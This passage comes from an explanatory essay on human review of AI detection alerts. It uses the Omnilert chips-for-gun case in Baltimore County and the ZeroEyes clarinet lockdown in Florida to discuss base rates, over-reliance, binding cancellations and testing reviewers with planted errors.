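On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its police and the school authorities. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun* reports two allegations that go beyond the inspector's findings. The students allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the officers had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns. A lawyer for the students told Kelleher (*AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun, US teenagers' lawsuit says*) that the case is about how people "allowed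 AI to substitute for their judgment". No court has ruled on their claims.

Omnilert apologised to the students. It said that the school's safety staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes, that everyone who received it was notified, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district declined to comment on the lawsuit. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), it defended using the system in all schools as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety.

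The right remedy depends on whether the inspector's account or the lawsuit's is correct. A clearer message might have prevented the police response if the principal never saw the cancellation, but it would have made no difference if the principal saw it and went ahead. In either case, the police could have avoided the confrontation by checking the alert's status before sending anyone.

### A clarinet in Florida

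Human analysts also failed to stop a false alert at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, on 9 December 2025, when a gun detector from the company ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. As Jacobs explains in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun*, footage of a suspected weapon goes to the company's analysts, who have to confirm it before they notify the school or the police. A police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025) describes the boy holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

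The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding anyone suspicious. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument (Zalaznick, *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun. It was a clarinet*). The image that the analysts had approved therefore contained enough detail to raise doubts, though this was probably easier to see once a search had found nothing.

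ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error", in a report excerpted by the AI Incident Database. He argued that it was better to send police than not to. If missing a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as a false armed response, he is right whenever the chance of a real gun is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

However, this argument would justify sending armed police to almost every alert, and it compares only two options. Analysts can also look at the image again, check another camera or call the school office, and they can tell officers that the image is ambiguous. These steps take time, which matters a lot in a shooting. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The school was using Omnilert too, but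 the gun never came into view of a camera running it, so there was no alert to review.

A supplier's invoice can usually wait a day, so there is much less reason to pay first and check later.

### Why nearly every alert is false

The inspector found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County required calling the police. The lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The two aren't quite equivalent, because an alert about a police officer's gun, for example, would be correct but need no police response. Still, most of the alerts were probably false, which can happen even with an accurate detector.

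Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events, and only one involves a real weapon. The detector catches 99% of real weapons and raises a false alert on 1% of the other events. It will then produce, on average,

0.99 × 1 = 0.99 real alerts
0.01 × 9,999 = 99.99 false alerts

Only about 1% of the detector's alerts are real (0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99)), even though it gives the right answer 99% of the time, because events without a weapon are so much more common. This is called the base-rate effect. Even if the detector raised false alerts on only 0.1% of events without a weapon, only about 9% of its alerts would be real.

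A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across the 7,000 cameras the district reports, that averages one false alert per camera every 583 days, which is very rare but still more frequent than guns at school.

Human review can help a lot here. The next table continues the invented example, with reviewers also wrongly canceling 1% of real alerts in the second and third rows.

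| Review | False alerts passed to police | Real alerts passed to police | Share of police calls that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Cancels 90% of false alerts | 10.0 | 0.98 | 9 |
| Cancels 99% of false alerts | 1.0 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Cancels every alert | 0 | 0 | No calls |

Even with very good reviewers, about half of police dispatches would be to harmless scenes. In the last row, a reviewer who cancels every alert without looking is still right 99% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a reviewer is paying attention.

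### When reviewers rely on the machine

People who check invoices face the opposite temptation, to approve without looking, because the model is usually right. In the earlier example, a firm with 20,000 invoices a month uses a confidence score to select 2,000 for review, including 50 of the 100 with a misread total. A clerk who approves all 2,000 without looking will be right 97.5% of the time. The firm will spend €4,000 a month on reviews at €2 each and still make all 100 wrong payments. If the clerk instead catches 80% of the errors, the firm will make 60 wrong payments, 50 of them on invoices that nobody reviewed.

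Over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer without checking it enough, but it can also affect people who do look at the evidence. A gun alert may lead a reviewer to look for a gun in the picture. Omnilert's spokesperson said the object in the Kenwood image still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. The student, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of chips.

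Over-reliance may explain the company's mistake, but the image may also have been ambiguous. Omnilert also considers a missed gun the worst outcome, so its staff have good reason to forward anything doubtful. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing the same images to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group that a detector had flagged them.

People miss errors even when they haven't seen a machine's answer. Experienced loan reviewers overlooked most of the forgeries in the study by Ren and colleagues, and experienced lawyers often made the wrong decision on legal invoices in the study by Whitehouse and colleagues.

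Neither study gives the catch rate for a clerk who compares an extracted total with an invoice. That task is much easier than spotting a forgery, so the rate should be much higher than it was for the loan reviewers. But a firm can't assume the rate is close to 100%, and it may fall as the clerk gets used to seeing correct totals.

### Making a cancellation stick

At Kenwood, the cancellation was just another message on a phone. The link and picture in the original alert still worked, and anyone who had received it could still call the police, so the inspector's concern about the number of recipients makes sense. At 12 false alerts a day, there would be about 4,400 a year. If each of 15 recipients overlooked the cancellation and called the police once in every 10,000 false alerts, the police would get six or seven such calls a year.

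Retraining makes such a mistake less likely, but it relies on people remembering a procedure when they think they are looking at a gun. It would be safer to store the cancellation as the alert's status and have every later step check that status. The old link would then open a page that shows "cancelled", the time and the reviewers' reason where zooming can't hide them. A police dispatcher who received a report based on the alert would look up the alert's number before sending officers.

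The block shouldn't stop a principal from calling the police with new evidence, such as a gun someone has seen in person, and a cancelled alert is no reason to ignore that report. A screenshot of the cancelled alert isn't new evidence. The dispatcher can check by asking what the caller has seen besides the picture.

When a clerk rejects an invoice, the rejection should block every payment for that supplier and invoice number, including one triggered by a second emailed copy, one already in the evening queue and one that a colleague enters by hand. The payment program should check the invoice's status just before sending the money, since an earlier check may miss a recent rejection. If a colleague wants to reopen the case, the software can require a reason and notify the clerk who rejected the invoice.

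### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer needs to see the extracted value beside the part of the page it came from, with enough of the surrounding page to show what the value means. The whole page should be one click away in case the system shows the wrong part.

For the most important fields, such as the total and the account number, it may be better to hide the model's answer until the clerk has typed what the page shows. Ordinary software then compares the two values. This takes longer, but the model's answer can't influence the clerk, and nobody can approve a field without looking at it. Typing errors will cause some false alarms, but the clerk and the model will rarely make the same mistake with a clearly printed number.

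Confidence scores can mislead reviewers too. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating. A reviewer could easily take this to mean a 90% chance of a gun, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 1% of alerts required calling the police. Any score shown to reviewers should be calibrated on past alerts.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' attention by adding records with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security uses a similar method. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes undercover audits in which investigators try to get simulated weapons and explosives past screeners.

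The calculation is the same as for certifying a confidence threshold. If a clerk catches all 59 randomly chosen planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the clerk misses at most 5% of errors of that kind. At €2 per review, the test costs €118 for each clerk, plus the time to prepare the records.

Errors planted to test the clerk should resemble the model's real ones, such as a subtotal returned as the total or a 1 read as a 7, and can be taken from its past errors. Catching an absurd total, such as €9,999,999, would show only that the clerk was paying minimal attention. The software also has to mark the test records internally so that a missed error can't trigger a payment.

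Planted errors also make mistakes more common in the queue. In the firm's monthly batch of 2,000 invoices with 50 real errors, 59 planted ones would raise the error rate from 2.5% to 5.3%. Clerks may then pay closer attention. This is a benefit if the firm keeps planting errors, but if it stops after one month, the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate afterwards.

A gun-detection system's cancellations should also be tested. The district could send a test alert, cancel it and see whether any recipient still reports it. Police dispatchers would have to know about the drill in advance, so that a failed test doesn't send armed officers to a school.
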